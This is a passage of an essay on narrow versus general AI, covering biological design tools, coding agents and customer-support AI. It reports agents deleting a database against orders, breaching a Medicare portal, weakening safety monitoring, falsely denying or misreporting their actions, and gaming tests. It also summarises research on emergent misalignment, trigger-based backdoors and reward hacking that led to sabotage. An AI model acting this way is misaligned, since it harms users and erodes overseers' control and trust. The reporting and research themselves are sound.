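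Those percentages represent four people and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Within its margin of error, the success rate with chatbots could be anywhere from about a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate. The chatbot group got further on most of the intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though it was still plausible that they had no effect. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches things that text can't.

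Chatbots made a much larger difference to work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. That is about three and a half times the original accuracy. The result is often quoted as "4.16 times more accurate", but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. Novices with chatbots still got most answers wrong, but the tests were very hard, and these novices did better than experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), which compares the two studies, concludes that the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones.

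It is uncertain how long the physical barriers will last. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that disputes how much hands-on skill matters and argues that trials of this kind understate the risk. The models in the laboratory trial date from mid-2025, and SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* shows that general models' scores on biological tests have kept rising since. Commercial laboratories that run experiments for remote customers could also reduce the need for manual skill. Neither study tested this arrangement, and *From Protocol to Pipette* calls for a trial of it.

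General-purpose agents may further narrow the gap between experts and novices by operating the specialised tools themselves. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (June 2026), Lee, Worland and colleagues reported that the seven agents they tested could choose biological tools and begin to use them. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, a set of tests from that September, suggests that leading models can reduce the expertise people need for significant parts of protein design. Neither study measured how much more a novice could achieve with an agent than without one, so the size of the effect is unknown.

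Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Transformer, for *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, that he expects biologists to routinely send their questions to an agent within a few years. The agent will call on a range of narrow tools and explain the results in ordinary language. This is close to Drexler's picture of general ability assembled from specialised services. It would be very useful to honest researchers, but it would also remove the difficulty that keeps many people from using these tools.

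### Safeguards for a tool with one domain

Developers train general assistants to decline requests that look harmful, a safeguard that most biological models lack. A model that reads and writes DNA receives a sequence with no explanation of its purpose, so it has no basis for refusing. Chan and colleagues conclude that the safety of biological models depends mostly on controls outside the model.

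Companies that run general assistants can also watch for misuse. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. Hiding a location doesn't prove intent to harm, since Anthropic doesn't offer Claude everywhere, but the company could see the requests. Someone who downloads an open-source biological tool can use it without the developer finding out, so a lack of reported misuse is weak evidence that none has happened.

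On the other hand, some safeguards are easier to define for a single domain. The developers of Evo 2 left viruses known to infect people out of its training data, which was fairly easy to do cleanly because biologists had already sorted genomes by species and viruses by host. Chatbot developers have a harder job, since the relevant knowledge may be scattered across textbooks, papers and forum posts that also teach ordinary biology.

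Excluding hazardous data from training has not proved a secure safeguard. Other researchers later gave Evo 2 modest ability with a human virus through further training. Researchers testing ESM3, a protein model whose makers had also removed hazardous data, got it to reconstruct known hazardous proteins in a large fraction of attempts. Leaving out data also makes models less useful for designing vaccines and treatments, which requires models that work well on human viruses.

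Managed access would let those people use the full model while keeping others out. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes such a system. Developers would assess a tool's risk, offer different levels of access, and check that users have a legitimate purpose. This seems much more practical for a virus-design model than for a chatbot, because relatively few people need to design viruses and most of them work at institutions that can vouch for them. Google DeepMind already gives only selected researchers access to AlphaProteo, which designs proteins that bind to a chosen target.

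Access controls depend on the developer keeping the model on its own computers. Once the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned), the developer can't withdraw them or see who uses them. The Frontier Model Forum warns that AI agents may also become able to recreate parts of a restricted tool from published research. It also cites experiments suggesting that safeguards inside individual tools will probably not be enough, because an agent may ignore or disable them. The companies that make agents would therefore have to restrict what the agents do with biological tools.

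Screening DNA orders avoids several of these problems because it applies no matter which model produced the design. To turn a genetic sequence into a virus, someone has to make the DNA, and most laboratories buy it from specialist companies. These companies can compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Researchers found that AI-redesigned versions of hazardous proteins could get past this screening. They told the companies privately, and updated software detected far more of the redesigned versions. Chan and colleagues still expect that better design tools will require better screening.

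DNA screening protects people only if nearly all suppliers do it, and an open letter in June 2026 called for governments to make it mandatory. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA on site, so manufacturers would need to build the checks into those machines. Toxic chemicals like those the 2022 model listed aren't made from DNA, so they require controls on chemical suppliers instead.

Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues for building several layers of defence before anyone shows that an AI-enabled biological weapon works. The last of these layers would be outbreak surveillance, which Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* includes among the places to reduce risk. Surveillance would also help against a natural epidemic, so it is worth having even if fears about AI turn out to be exaggerated.

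### Loss of control and misuse

Narrowness does reduce the risk of losing control. A protein model running by itself has none of the three things that Bengio and colleagues consider necessary for loss of control, since it lacks the skills to undermine its operators, has no tendency to try, and can affect the world only through the people who read its output. Its mistakes usually result in failed experiments. Making it much better at biology would not change this, which is a strong point in favour of Aguirre's view that a system can be superhuman in one field and still be controllable.

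But this protection applies only to the model by itself. The Frontier Model Forum worries that agents will carry out more biological work with little human involvement, which would make harmful activity harder to notice or stop. If an agent escaped its developers' control, access to a powerful design tool would make it more dangerous, even though the tool itself has no goals and cannot act. Anyone assessing the tool's loss-of-control risk would need to know which agents could use it.

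Narrowness does much less to prevent misuse, because the attacker supplies the goal and carries out the plan. It may even make misuse easier in one respect, since a narrow biological model cannot refuse a harmful request. A world without general assistants would still be somewhat safer from misuse, because novices would have no assistant to explain or operate the specialised tools. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, considers lower barriers to misuse the most immediate danger, so this benefit could be substantial. But removing general assistants would not stop skilled biologists or government weapons programmes, which are best able to use the specialised tools to cause greater harm than was possible before.

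A rule based on generality would also put a mammogram reader and a virus-design model in the same class, although only the virus-design model could contribute to a pandemic. Regulators would need a second test, based on the worst thing a competent person could do with the system. Aguirre's footnote about virology systems allows for such a test, and for biological tools that footnote matters more than the rest of his classification.

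## Coding assistants: how a bounded product became an agent

A virus-design model stays narrow unless someone retrains it, but a bounded product built on a general model can change much faster, as coding assistants have. The first popular one was Copilot, from GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code. GitHub released a preview in June 2021. Copilot suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed, and the programmer pressed a key to accept them or kept typing to ignore them. It was a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because a person decided whether to use each suggestion.

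Copilot only made suggestions because GitHub designed it that way. OpenAI had made the model behind it by training a version of GPT-3, its general language model, on public code. As models improved, GitHub and its rivals gave them more to do.

| Date | Product | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Copilot preview | Suggested the next lines of code |
| 2023 | Copilot Chat | Answered questions and wrote longer passages for the programmer to use |
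| February 2025 | Previews of Copilot's agent mode and Anthropic's Claude Code | Edited several files, ran the program, read the errors and tried again |
| May 2025 | Copilot's coding agent and OpenAI's Codex, both on remote computers | Took a written task and submitted finished code |
| October 2026 | Copilot projects | Ran agents on several codebases at once |

The biggest change came in February 2025. Until then, a programmer had to look at each piece of code at least long enough to decide whether to use it. An agent that runs its own code and fixes its own errors can go through dozens of versions that nobody sees. With the products of May 2025, the person decides only at the end, when the agent submits a pull request, which is a proposed change that someone must accept before it joins the project.

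In 2026 the products also became more general. An April update let Codex operate other programs on a user's computer, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 in *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026). OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that by June about a fifth of Codex users were not developers. Anthropic built a similar agent for office work and in September began merging it with its ordinary chatbot. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, quotes the company as saying that users can now go from a simple question to a long task in the same conversation. Such a product acts as a tool or an agent depending on the request, so users no longer choose between the two.

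### How many people use them

Companies count users differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Copilot's widely quoted 20 million users, from July 2025, included everyone who had ever tried it, as Windows Report's *GitHub Copilot Hits 20 Million Users as AI Coding Market Heats Up* points out. A better figure is the 4.7 million paying subscribers GitHub reported in January 2026, up 75% in a year (CFOtech, *GitHub Copilot surges as Agent HQ targets AI ecosystem*, 2026).

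Codex had about 600,000 weekly users at the start of 2026. It had 1.6 million by March, according to Kahn's *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (2026), and more than 5 million by June. In October, 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026) put the number above 40 million, but this includes users of ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for office tasks. In July, 字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) criticized OpenAI for merging the two counts without saying what made a user "active". Some of the growth may therefore be ChatGPT customers who tried a new feature.

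Revenue is better evidence that people value a product. Anthropic (2026) said in February that Claude Code's annualized revenue was more than $2.5 billion, double the figure at the start of January. 虎嗅网's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) reports that it passed $10 billion at the end of April and $14 billion in June. The research firm Sacra estimated about $8 billion for May, so the later figures are uncertain, but even by Sacra's estimate, revenue roughly tripled between February and May.

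JetBrains, which sells coding tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. In its *AI Coding Agents* (2026), 90% said they used coding agents at work at least weekly, and 68% said they used them daily. Claude Code's share of developers had risen from 18% in January to 39%, while Copilot's had fallen from 29% to 21% over a year.

Most of these developers had not handed all their coding to agents. According to JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), they estimated that on average agents wrote 47% of their code, while they wrote 38% with some AI help and 27% by hand. The figures add up to more than 100% because people answered in ranges. Only about 22% left more than four-fifths of their code to agents. Developers therefore still use suggestion tools, though agents now write more of the code.

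### Models, buyers and rivals

Gwern predicted that tools would become agents because customers prefer finished work to advice. Coding assistants did become agents, but customer demand was only part of the cause.

Coding assistants became agents when they did because the models improved. OpenAI's 2021 model solved 28.8% of a set of short exercises at the first attempt, which was good enough for suggestions but not for unchecked work. In October 2023, Jimenez and colleagues published SWE-bench, a test made from real problems in GitHub projects, and the best model they tried fixed 1.96% of them. In February 2025, Anthropic reported 62.3% on a checked subset of SWE-bench for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it released together with Claude Code.

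In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems become more driven as developers train them on harder problems, because longer tasks require more initiative. Their argument has some support, since companies now train models directly on long coding tasks. But training alone can't explain why companies chose to sell agents, because a company can still limit a very capable model to making suggestions. Feng and colleagues showed that one model can work at any of five levels of autonomy.

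Demand explains more of that choice. Copilot's falling share doesn't clearly show that buyers wanted agents, because Copilot had an agent mode throughout the year in which its share fell. Customers may simply have preferred a better agent. How people use a product after adopting it is better evidence. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users still monitored its work, and interrupted it more often than new users did, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%.

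Rivalry mostly affected how quickly coding assistants became agents. GitHub, Anthropic and OpenAI released coding agents within about three months in early 2025. *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*, by 董, reports that Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% in July 2026, hours after OpenAI announced 7 million users. OpenAI had already lifted some of its own limits.

Pricing has also changed. Copilot moved to usage-based pricing in June 2026, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), and since October large GitHub customers have been able to use every Copilot feature without a separate subscription and pay for the computing they consume. An agent that works for an hour uses far more computing than an autocomplete. That extra computing costs the seller money under a flat fee but brings in revenue under usage-based pricing, so Microsoft and its rivals now have a direct financial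 reason to encourage customers to give agents longer tasks.

Agents opened more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. Their share could have grown this much without people opening fewer pull requests. If people opened 83 of every 100 in March and the same number in September, agents would have reached 40% by going from 17 to about 55. Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, also reports that developers sent code to the site 17.9 billion times in the year, more than in the previous two years combined.

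Someone has to review the code that agents write, or decide not to. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026) examined 268 agent-written pull requests that established public projects accepted in July and August. Of these, 54.5% had no human reviewer on GitHub. The sample is small, and a programmer may have read the code on their own computer before submitting it. Still, the argument from Amdahl's law would predict this result.

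Human review is also easier to remove in coding than in most fields, because programmers can test code automatically and restore an earlier version if something goes wrong. A hospital can't undo harm to a patient this way. The move from tools to agents in coding is therefore strong evidence that the same move will happen where mistakes are easy to find and undo, but much weaker evidence about other work.

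### Whether developers work faster

The first well-known trial tested Copilot as an autocomplete. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng and colleagues (2023) asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript and gave a random group access to Copilot. That group took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, a saving of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). GitHub funded the research, according to SQ Magazine. Writing a small program from scratch is also close to an ideal task for an AI model trained on thousands of similar ones.

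Gains in real jobs were smaller. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui and colleagues combined results from experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a large manufacturer. Developers who used the assistant completed about 26% more tasks, with a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. Less experienced developers gained more.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, got a very different result in 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers to work on large open-source projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, each expected to take about two hours, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

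The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed they had saved 20%. They knew their projects extremely well, so they had less to gain from help, and they spent time reading the AI's suggestions but accepted fewer than 44% of them. METR warned against applying the result to other developers or later models. The gap between the developers' estimates and the measured times is probably the more lasting finding, because most claims about productivity rely on self-reports.

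METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported in February 2026 that it would have to change the design. The ten developers who returned from the first study were now an estimated 18% faster with AI, with a plausible range from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were an estimated 4% faster, with a range that also included no effect. But many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. These were presumably the tasks where AI would have helped most, so METR thought its figures were likely to understate the benefit.

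That trial also predates the strongest agents. In November 2026, METR estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. The estimate covers a whole company with early access to its own models, so an ordinary firm can't use it to predict how much faster its programmers will get.

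Senior developers now rely on agents somewhat more than juniors do. JetBrains found that about a quarter of senior developers left over 80% of their code to agents, a larger share than among juniors, who tended to write code with AI assistance. Autocomplete, by contrast, had helped the least experienced developers most. One likely reason for the reversal is that whoever uses an agent must be able to describe a large task and notice when the result is wrong, which is relevant to concerns about young people's jobs.

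### Rewriting whole programs

In July 2026, Jarred Sumner described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how Claude translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, into the programming language Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the work took 11 days with one engineer supervising. In November, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, described how GitHub rebuilt the software that runs Copilot's agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work, with support from a team, and estimated the AI bill at about $120,000. The engineer thought the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

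Neither project had a comparison group, and both come from companies that sell coding agents, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. The developers in METR's study also got estimates like the "year or two" one wrong. But they were off by about 40 percentage points, and an error of that size couldn't make a job that takes one engineer months look like years of work for a team.

Nobody could have read all the new code at that pace, because covering 535,000 lines in 11 eight-hour working days would mean reading about 100 lines a minute without a break. Confidence in the result has to come from running the new program and comparing it with the old one. The rewrite poses the same problem as Yudkowsky's plan that no person can check, except that here the old program defines the right behaviour. Most new software has no existing program to compare it with. METR's first trial therefore contradicts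 these rewrites less than it seems to, because the developers in the trial spent much of their time judging code against unwritten standards.

### What agents can do that suggestions can't

Tools that only suggest code had risks too. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce and colleagues tested Copilot in 89 situations where a programmer could easily introduce a security flaw. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it produced were vulnerable. A programmer who accepts such code can expose customers' data.

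Agents can also do damage before anyone sees their work. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of a project run by the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it not to change anything. It then wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data.

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, *Fortune* reported that month. In the most serious known case outside the technology industry, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The government heard about it only in September, *Information Age* reported in November. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".

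On October 20, OpenAI described two more cases, ABC News reported. In both, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the agents might only have been too persistent in finishing their work, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

A product that only makes suggestions could not have caused the Medicare breach, because it can't connect to anything. A person might have used its code to break in, but they would have had to choose the target themselves, which would make it ordinary misuse. It is less clear that such a product would have prevented the deleted database and the weakened monitoring, since an autocomplete could have suggested the same commands and a hurried engineer could have accepted them without reading. Lemkin, though, would have had to run a command that went against his own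 instructions. A suggest-only product therefore does offer protection, but for mistakes inside a company's own systems, that protection depends on how carefully people read the suggestions.

These cases don't show how common such behaviour is. OpenAI decides which incidents to publish, and nobody outside the company knows how many tasks its agents carried out in the same months. With tens of millions of users, a very low failure rate could still produce many incidents.

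A coding agent is also hard to limit in the way Hong and colleagues limited their airline agent, because it usually has a command line, through which it can do almost anything the computer allows. Its owner can run it on an isolated copy of the project, with no passwords and no internet connection, and it will still write a lot of useful code. But many tasks require downloading other people's software or testing against a live service, and each exception weakens the isolation.

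### Narrow training, broad effects

Agents' permissions are a visible risk of coding products. A less obvious one comes from training a general model on code.

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to a request for code with code that has a security hole, without mentioning the hole. None of the examples discussed people, politics or AI. When the researchers then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humanity, praised dictators or gave dangerous advice. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a larger set of questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, which is the fairer estimate.

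A model trained on secure code behaved normally. So did a model trained on the same insecure code after the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure examples for a class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the misbehavior. The model probably learned something broader from the original examples, such as being an assistant that harms its users, and applied it elsewhere.

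In another version, the researchers trained the model to write insecure code only when a particular marker appeared in the request. It then gave disturbing answers only when the marker was present, so a tester who didn't know about it would have found nothing wrong.

Other groups soon found the same effect without any code. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips for extreme sports, including in a model with only half a billion parameters. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traced it to a pattern of activity in the model that resembled a villainous character. Strengthening this pattern made the model's answers worse, and weakening it improved them. Training on about 120 good examples was enough to bring the model back to normal.

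These experiments are relevant to real coding assistants because coding agents do learn to cheat, even though no sensible company would deliberately train its product on sabotaged code. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Anthropic's own report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed tests by returning the expected answer, or by changing the test, instead of solving the problem.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied how learning to cheat on programming tasks affects a model's other behavior. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real tasks that Anthropic had used for its own models and that they knew were open to cheating. After the model learned to cheat, it also began to reason about deceiving its developers and to cooperate with imaginary criminals. When asked to help write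 software for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. The documents made cheating more likely than it would be in normal training, but companies use tasks and rewards of this kind.

Ordinary safety training on conversations made this model behave well in conversation, but the model kept misbehaving when it acted as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked much better. It still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Like the class exercise in the earlier experiment, this permission changed what the cheating implied about the model's role.

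Buyers therefore can't infer much about how a model will behave from its product's narrow purpose. If the small model that calculates loads on rotating shafts were trained on bad examples, it would give wrong answers about shafts, but it has learned nothing about people or power that the training could distort. A coding assistant built on a general model has learned about both, so bad training could affect how it treats those subjects even if customers only ask for code. Its maker would have to test the model on subjects far from programming after each round of training, both in conversation and as an agent.

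## Customer support: the same technology as assistant and as replacement

Customer support allows a better comparison than programming between AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them. Coding assistants gained autonomy so quickly that nobody can say how programmers would have fared with tools that only made suggestions. In customer support, one company used a model from OpenAI's GPT family to suggest replies for its support workers to send, while another worked with OpenAI on a chatbot that answers customers directly. Economists have measured the effects of the first product in detail, but most of the figures on the second come from the company that uses it.

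### An assistant that suggests replies

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support workers at a Fortune 500 company that sells business software to small American firms. Most were in the Philippines. The workers answered technical questions, such as how to handle payroll taxes or recover a lost login, by text chat. A typical chat took about 40 minutes.

The assistant was a GPT model with further training on the company's past chats. The training data recorded whether each chat had solved the problem, how long it took, and whether the worker was one of the company's best. The software monitored each conversation and showed the worker suggested replies and links to technical documents. It was strictly a tool, because customers saw a suggestion only if the worker sent it. Workers followed 38% of suggestions on average.

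The company couldn't give everyone the assistant at once. Each worker first had to attend a three-hour online session, only two people could teach it, and the budget limited the number of licences. Access therefore spread gradually, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, and eventually reached 1,636 workers. This allowed the researchers to compare how a worker's output changed after getting the assistant with how it changed among colleagues who didn't have it yet. In simplified form, they estimated:

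problems solved per hour = worker's usual level + effect of the month + effect of time in the job + *β* × access

Access is 1 once a worker has the assistant and 0 before that, so *β* is the gain from the assistant. Workers with the assistant solved 2.5 problems an hour, almost 50% more than the 1.7 solved by workers who never got it. But those who got it had already been solving 2.0 an hour, and people also improve with experience. With the other terms adjusting for both, *β* was 0.30 problems an hour, or 15% of the earlier average.

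Managers decided who would get the assistant first, so they might have favoured people who were about to improve anyway. The company had also run a pilot with about 50 workers, giving the assistant to a randomly chosen half. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gain there, but they could identify only the 22 workers with the assistant and not the control group, so they had to compare them with other workers.

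Part of the gain came from chats taking 8.5% less time, and most of the rest came from workers handling more chats at once. The quality of their work did not fall on average, as the share of problems solved rose by a statistically insignificant 1.3 percentage points and customer satisfaction hardly changed.

### Who gained from the suggestions

The gains varied widely between workers. The least skilled fifth solved 36% more problems an hour. The most skilled fifth solved no more than before, and their success rate and customer ratings fell slightly. New workers with the assistant solved 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that those without it took eight to ten months to reach.

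The likely reason is that the model had learned from the best workers' chats, so it could pass on their methods to novices but had little to offer the experts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say its suggestions may have distracted the best workers, or tempted them to send an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. Even so, these workers followed the suggestions more over time. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also found signs that an assistant can disrupt top performers' work, so the problem probably isn't limited to one company.

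The assistant helped most with moderately rare problems, shortening those chats by 14%, compared with about 10% for the most common ones. Most workers already know how to handle common problems such as password resets, and the model had few examples of the rarest problems to learn from. A company could use this result to show suggestions mainly to novices and on unfamiliar topics, and not to experts.

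Novices also became less likely to quit. The share of workers with less than six months in the job who left fell from 25% by about 10 percentage points. Customers had become politer and asked for a manager almost a quarter less often, which may have made the job more bearable. But the evidence on quitting is weaker than the evidence on output, because a person leaves a job only once and the researchers couldn't compare the same worker before and after. The company may also have given licences to people it expected to stay.

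Software failures sometimes shut the assistant down for minutes or hours, which made it possible to test whether workers had learned from using it. During these outages, workers who had used it for only a month were not much faster than before they had it. Those who had used it for three months were faster even without its help, but only if they had followed its suggestions closely from the start.

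This suggests real learning, though the evidence is rough. Chats were 15% to 25% shorter than before the rollout when the assistant was down, but only 10% to 15% shorter when it was working. The assistant is unlikely to have helped more when it was off, so the failures probably coincided with easier questions. The data on these chats also cover only their length, and a short chat may leave the problem unsolved.

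### Klarna's replacement for support workers

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, launched its chatbot in early 2024. Klarna said that in the first month the chatbot handled 2.3 million chats, two-thirds of the total, and resolved them in under two minutes on average (10minhotel, *Klarna changes its AI tune and again recruits humans for customer service*). It also said the chatbot was doing the work of 700 support workers. That August, Fortune (2024) reported that the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, hoped to shrink the workforce to 2,000, from a peak of 5,000.

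These two claims are mostly about different people. Klarna outsources customer service, as Fortune noted, so most of the 700 jobs would have been at other companies and not in Klarna's own headcount. That headcount began to fall before the chatbot existed. Klarna froze hiring in 2023, and Finextra reports that it went from 5,000 employees to 3,800 in about a year by not replacing people who left. The chatbot can explain only part of that fall, if any.

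In May 2025 Siemiatkowski announced that Klarna was recruiting people for customer service again, so that customers could always reach a human. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes a test in which people log in and work remotely, "in an Uber-type of setup", and reports that Klarna hoped they would replace "the few thousand human agents" it outsourced. The plan was therefore to replace one group of support workers with another, and the chatbot still handled two-thirds of inquiries, although many reports treated the announcement as a retreat from AI. Klarna also moved some employees from marketing, engineering and legal teams into customer service. CX Today's *Klarna Redeploys Staff to Customer Service* quotes Business Insider as saying that the number of employees moved was unclear.

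It is also unclear how good the chatbot's service was. Gizmodo wrote that it had done the work of "700 really bad agents", but this is a journalist's judgement. Klarna reported a 25% drop in repeat inquiries, which could mean that customers' problems were solved or that customers gave up. The software company's figures on solved problems and customer satisfaction are much more informative.

By November 2025, Siemiatkowski said the chatbot could do the work of 853 full-time workers and had saved $60 million, CX Dive (2025) reported. An analyst at the research firm Forrester told the same outlet that Klarna had "overpivoted" to AI. *Klarna's AI-Driven Customer Service Strategy Faces Challenges* (Miller, 2026), a short market report with the most recent figures, describes a mix of AI and human workers, with the chatbot handling about 1.3 million inquiries a month and doing the work of around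 800 people. That is far fewer inquiries than in the first month, perhaps because customers had fewer questions, people took over some of the work, or Klarna changed how it counts.

The number of employees is better documented. Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*, which covers the Swedish holding company that owns its bank, lists 2,795 employees at the end of 2025, down from 3,422 a year earlier, and 354 consultants, down from 419. Because 740 employees left during the year, Klarna must have hired only about 110 to 170 people, depending on which of the report's two figures for the start of the year is right. The renewed recruitment for customer service was therefore either small or mostly outside the payroll. The staff tables don't count outsourced support workers, so they don't show how many people answer Klarna's customers.

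Demand for Klarna's services grew over the same period. Klarna said in February 2026 that revenue had risen 104% since the end of 2022 while headcount had fallen 49%. It attributes this to AI but has no comparison group, and any company that outsources support will show higher revenue per employee because those workers aren't counted in its headcount. Klarna (2026) reported 27% more revenue in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and Retail-News' *Payment* (2026) gives 12% for the third.

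In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia replaced 45 call-centre roles with voice bots. CX Today reports that customers then flooded the bank with unresolved problems, and that within days it was reversing the decision and rehiring staff. This is clearer evidence of a failed replacement than anything from Klarna, but it involves only 45 jobs. CX Today also mentions a forecast by the research firm Gartner that half of the companies planning to cut customer service staff because of AI will drop those plans by 2027, which would still leave the other half going ahead.

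### How many workers a company needs

An assistant that keeps a person in every conversation can still reduce employment. If output per worker rises by a fraction *g* and demand rises by a fraction *d*, the number of workers changes as follows:

new workforce / old workforce = (1 + *d*) / (1 + *g*)

If demand didn't change, the 15% productivity gain at the software company would let it do the same work with 13% fewer workers (1/1.15 ≈ 0.87). Brynjolfsson and colleagues roughly estimate 12% fewer hours of work. Demand would have to grow by 15% to keep everyone employed.

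The same method works for a chatbot that takes over some of the conversations. Klarna claimed that its chatbot handled two-thirds of chats, but it almost certainly took over less than two-thirds of the work. If 700 people could have handled those chats, and all chats took equally long, another 350 could have handled the rest. Yet Klarna was still outsourcing support to a few thousand people in 2025. The chatbot must have taken the quick questions, or these people also did other work, such as answering the phone. If "a few thousand" means 2,000, the chatbot had taken over the work of 700 people out of 2,700, or about 26%.

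| Change | Workers needed if demand is fixed | Growth in demand that would save every job |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant raises output per worker by 15% | 13% fewer | 15% |
| Chatbot does the work of 700 people out of 2,700 | 26% fewer | 35% |
| Chatbot takes two-thirds of chats, all equally long | 67% fewer | 200% |

The middle row is only a rough guess, but it suggests that Klarna's chatbot replaced about twice as much labour as the suggestion tool could have, not five times as much. A better assistant could easily narrow the difference. With the tool, the least skilled fifth of workers at the software company solved 36% more problems an hour, so a department of only such workers would also need about 26% fewer people. The model behind that assistant dates from 2020 and 2021, and current models might well raise output more.

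Even if an assistant and a chatbot save the same amount of labour, they affect jobs differently when customers ask more questions. People using an assistant still have to answer the extra questions, so growth creates work. A chatbot can answer all the easy ones at almost no extra cost, so higher demand saves jobs only if it brings more of the questions that the chatbot can't handle.

As a general rule, employment depends on how much more people buy when a service gets cheaper or better. Suppose a company charged for support and passed on all its savings. A 15% gain in output per worker would cut the labour cost of each answer by 13%. If wages made up the whole price, the price would also fall by 13%, and employment would hold up if customers bought 15% more. If wages made up only half of the price, it would fall by about 6.5%, and customers would have to respond roughly twice as strongly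 to the price cut to buy the same 15% more. Critics of pro-worker AI use this rule to argue that no design can guarantee jobs.

Most customers don't pay for support directly, and the main burden on them is time and annoyance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that many people may avoid customer service because of long waits, so faster service could attract more questions. But better service can also reduce demand, because customers whose problems are solved the first time don't need to ask again. If Klarna's 25% drop in repeat inquiries reflects solved problems, it is good for customers and means less work for support staff.

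Growth in the company's sales could also save jobs. If customers' questions rose in line with revenue, Klarna's 27% growth in the second quarter of 2026 would more than offset a 15% gain in output, but its 12% growth in the third quarter would fall just short. However, Klarna says revenue per active customer grew 24% in the second quarter, so most of the growth came from existing customers, who may not have 24% more questions.

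A company can make cuts of this size without dismissing anyone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% of contact-centre workers leave each year. At that rate, a company that stopped replacing them would be 13% smaller in less than three months. The people it would otherwise have hired lose out, but layoff counts don't include them. They are mostly novices, who gain the most from an assistant once in the job.

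### What managers decided

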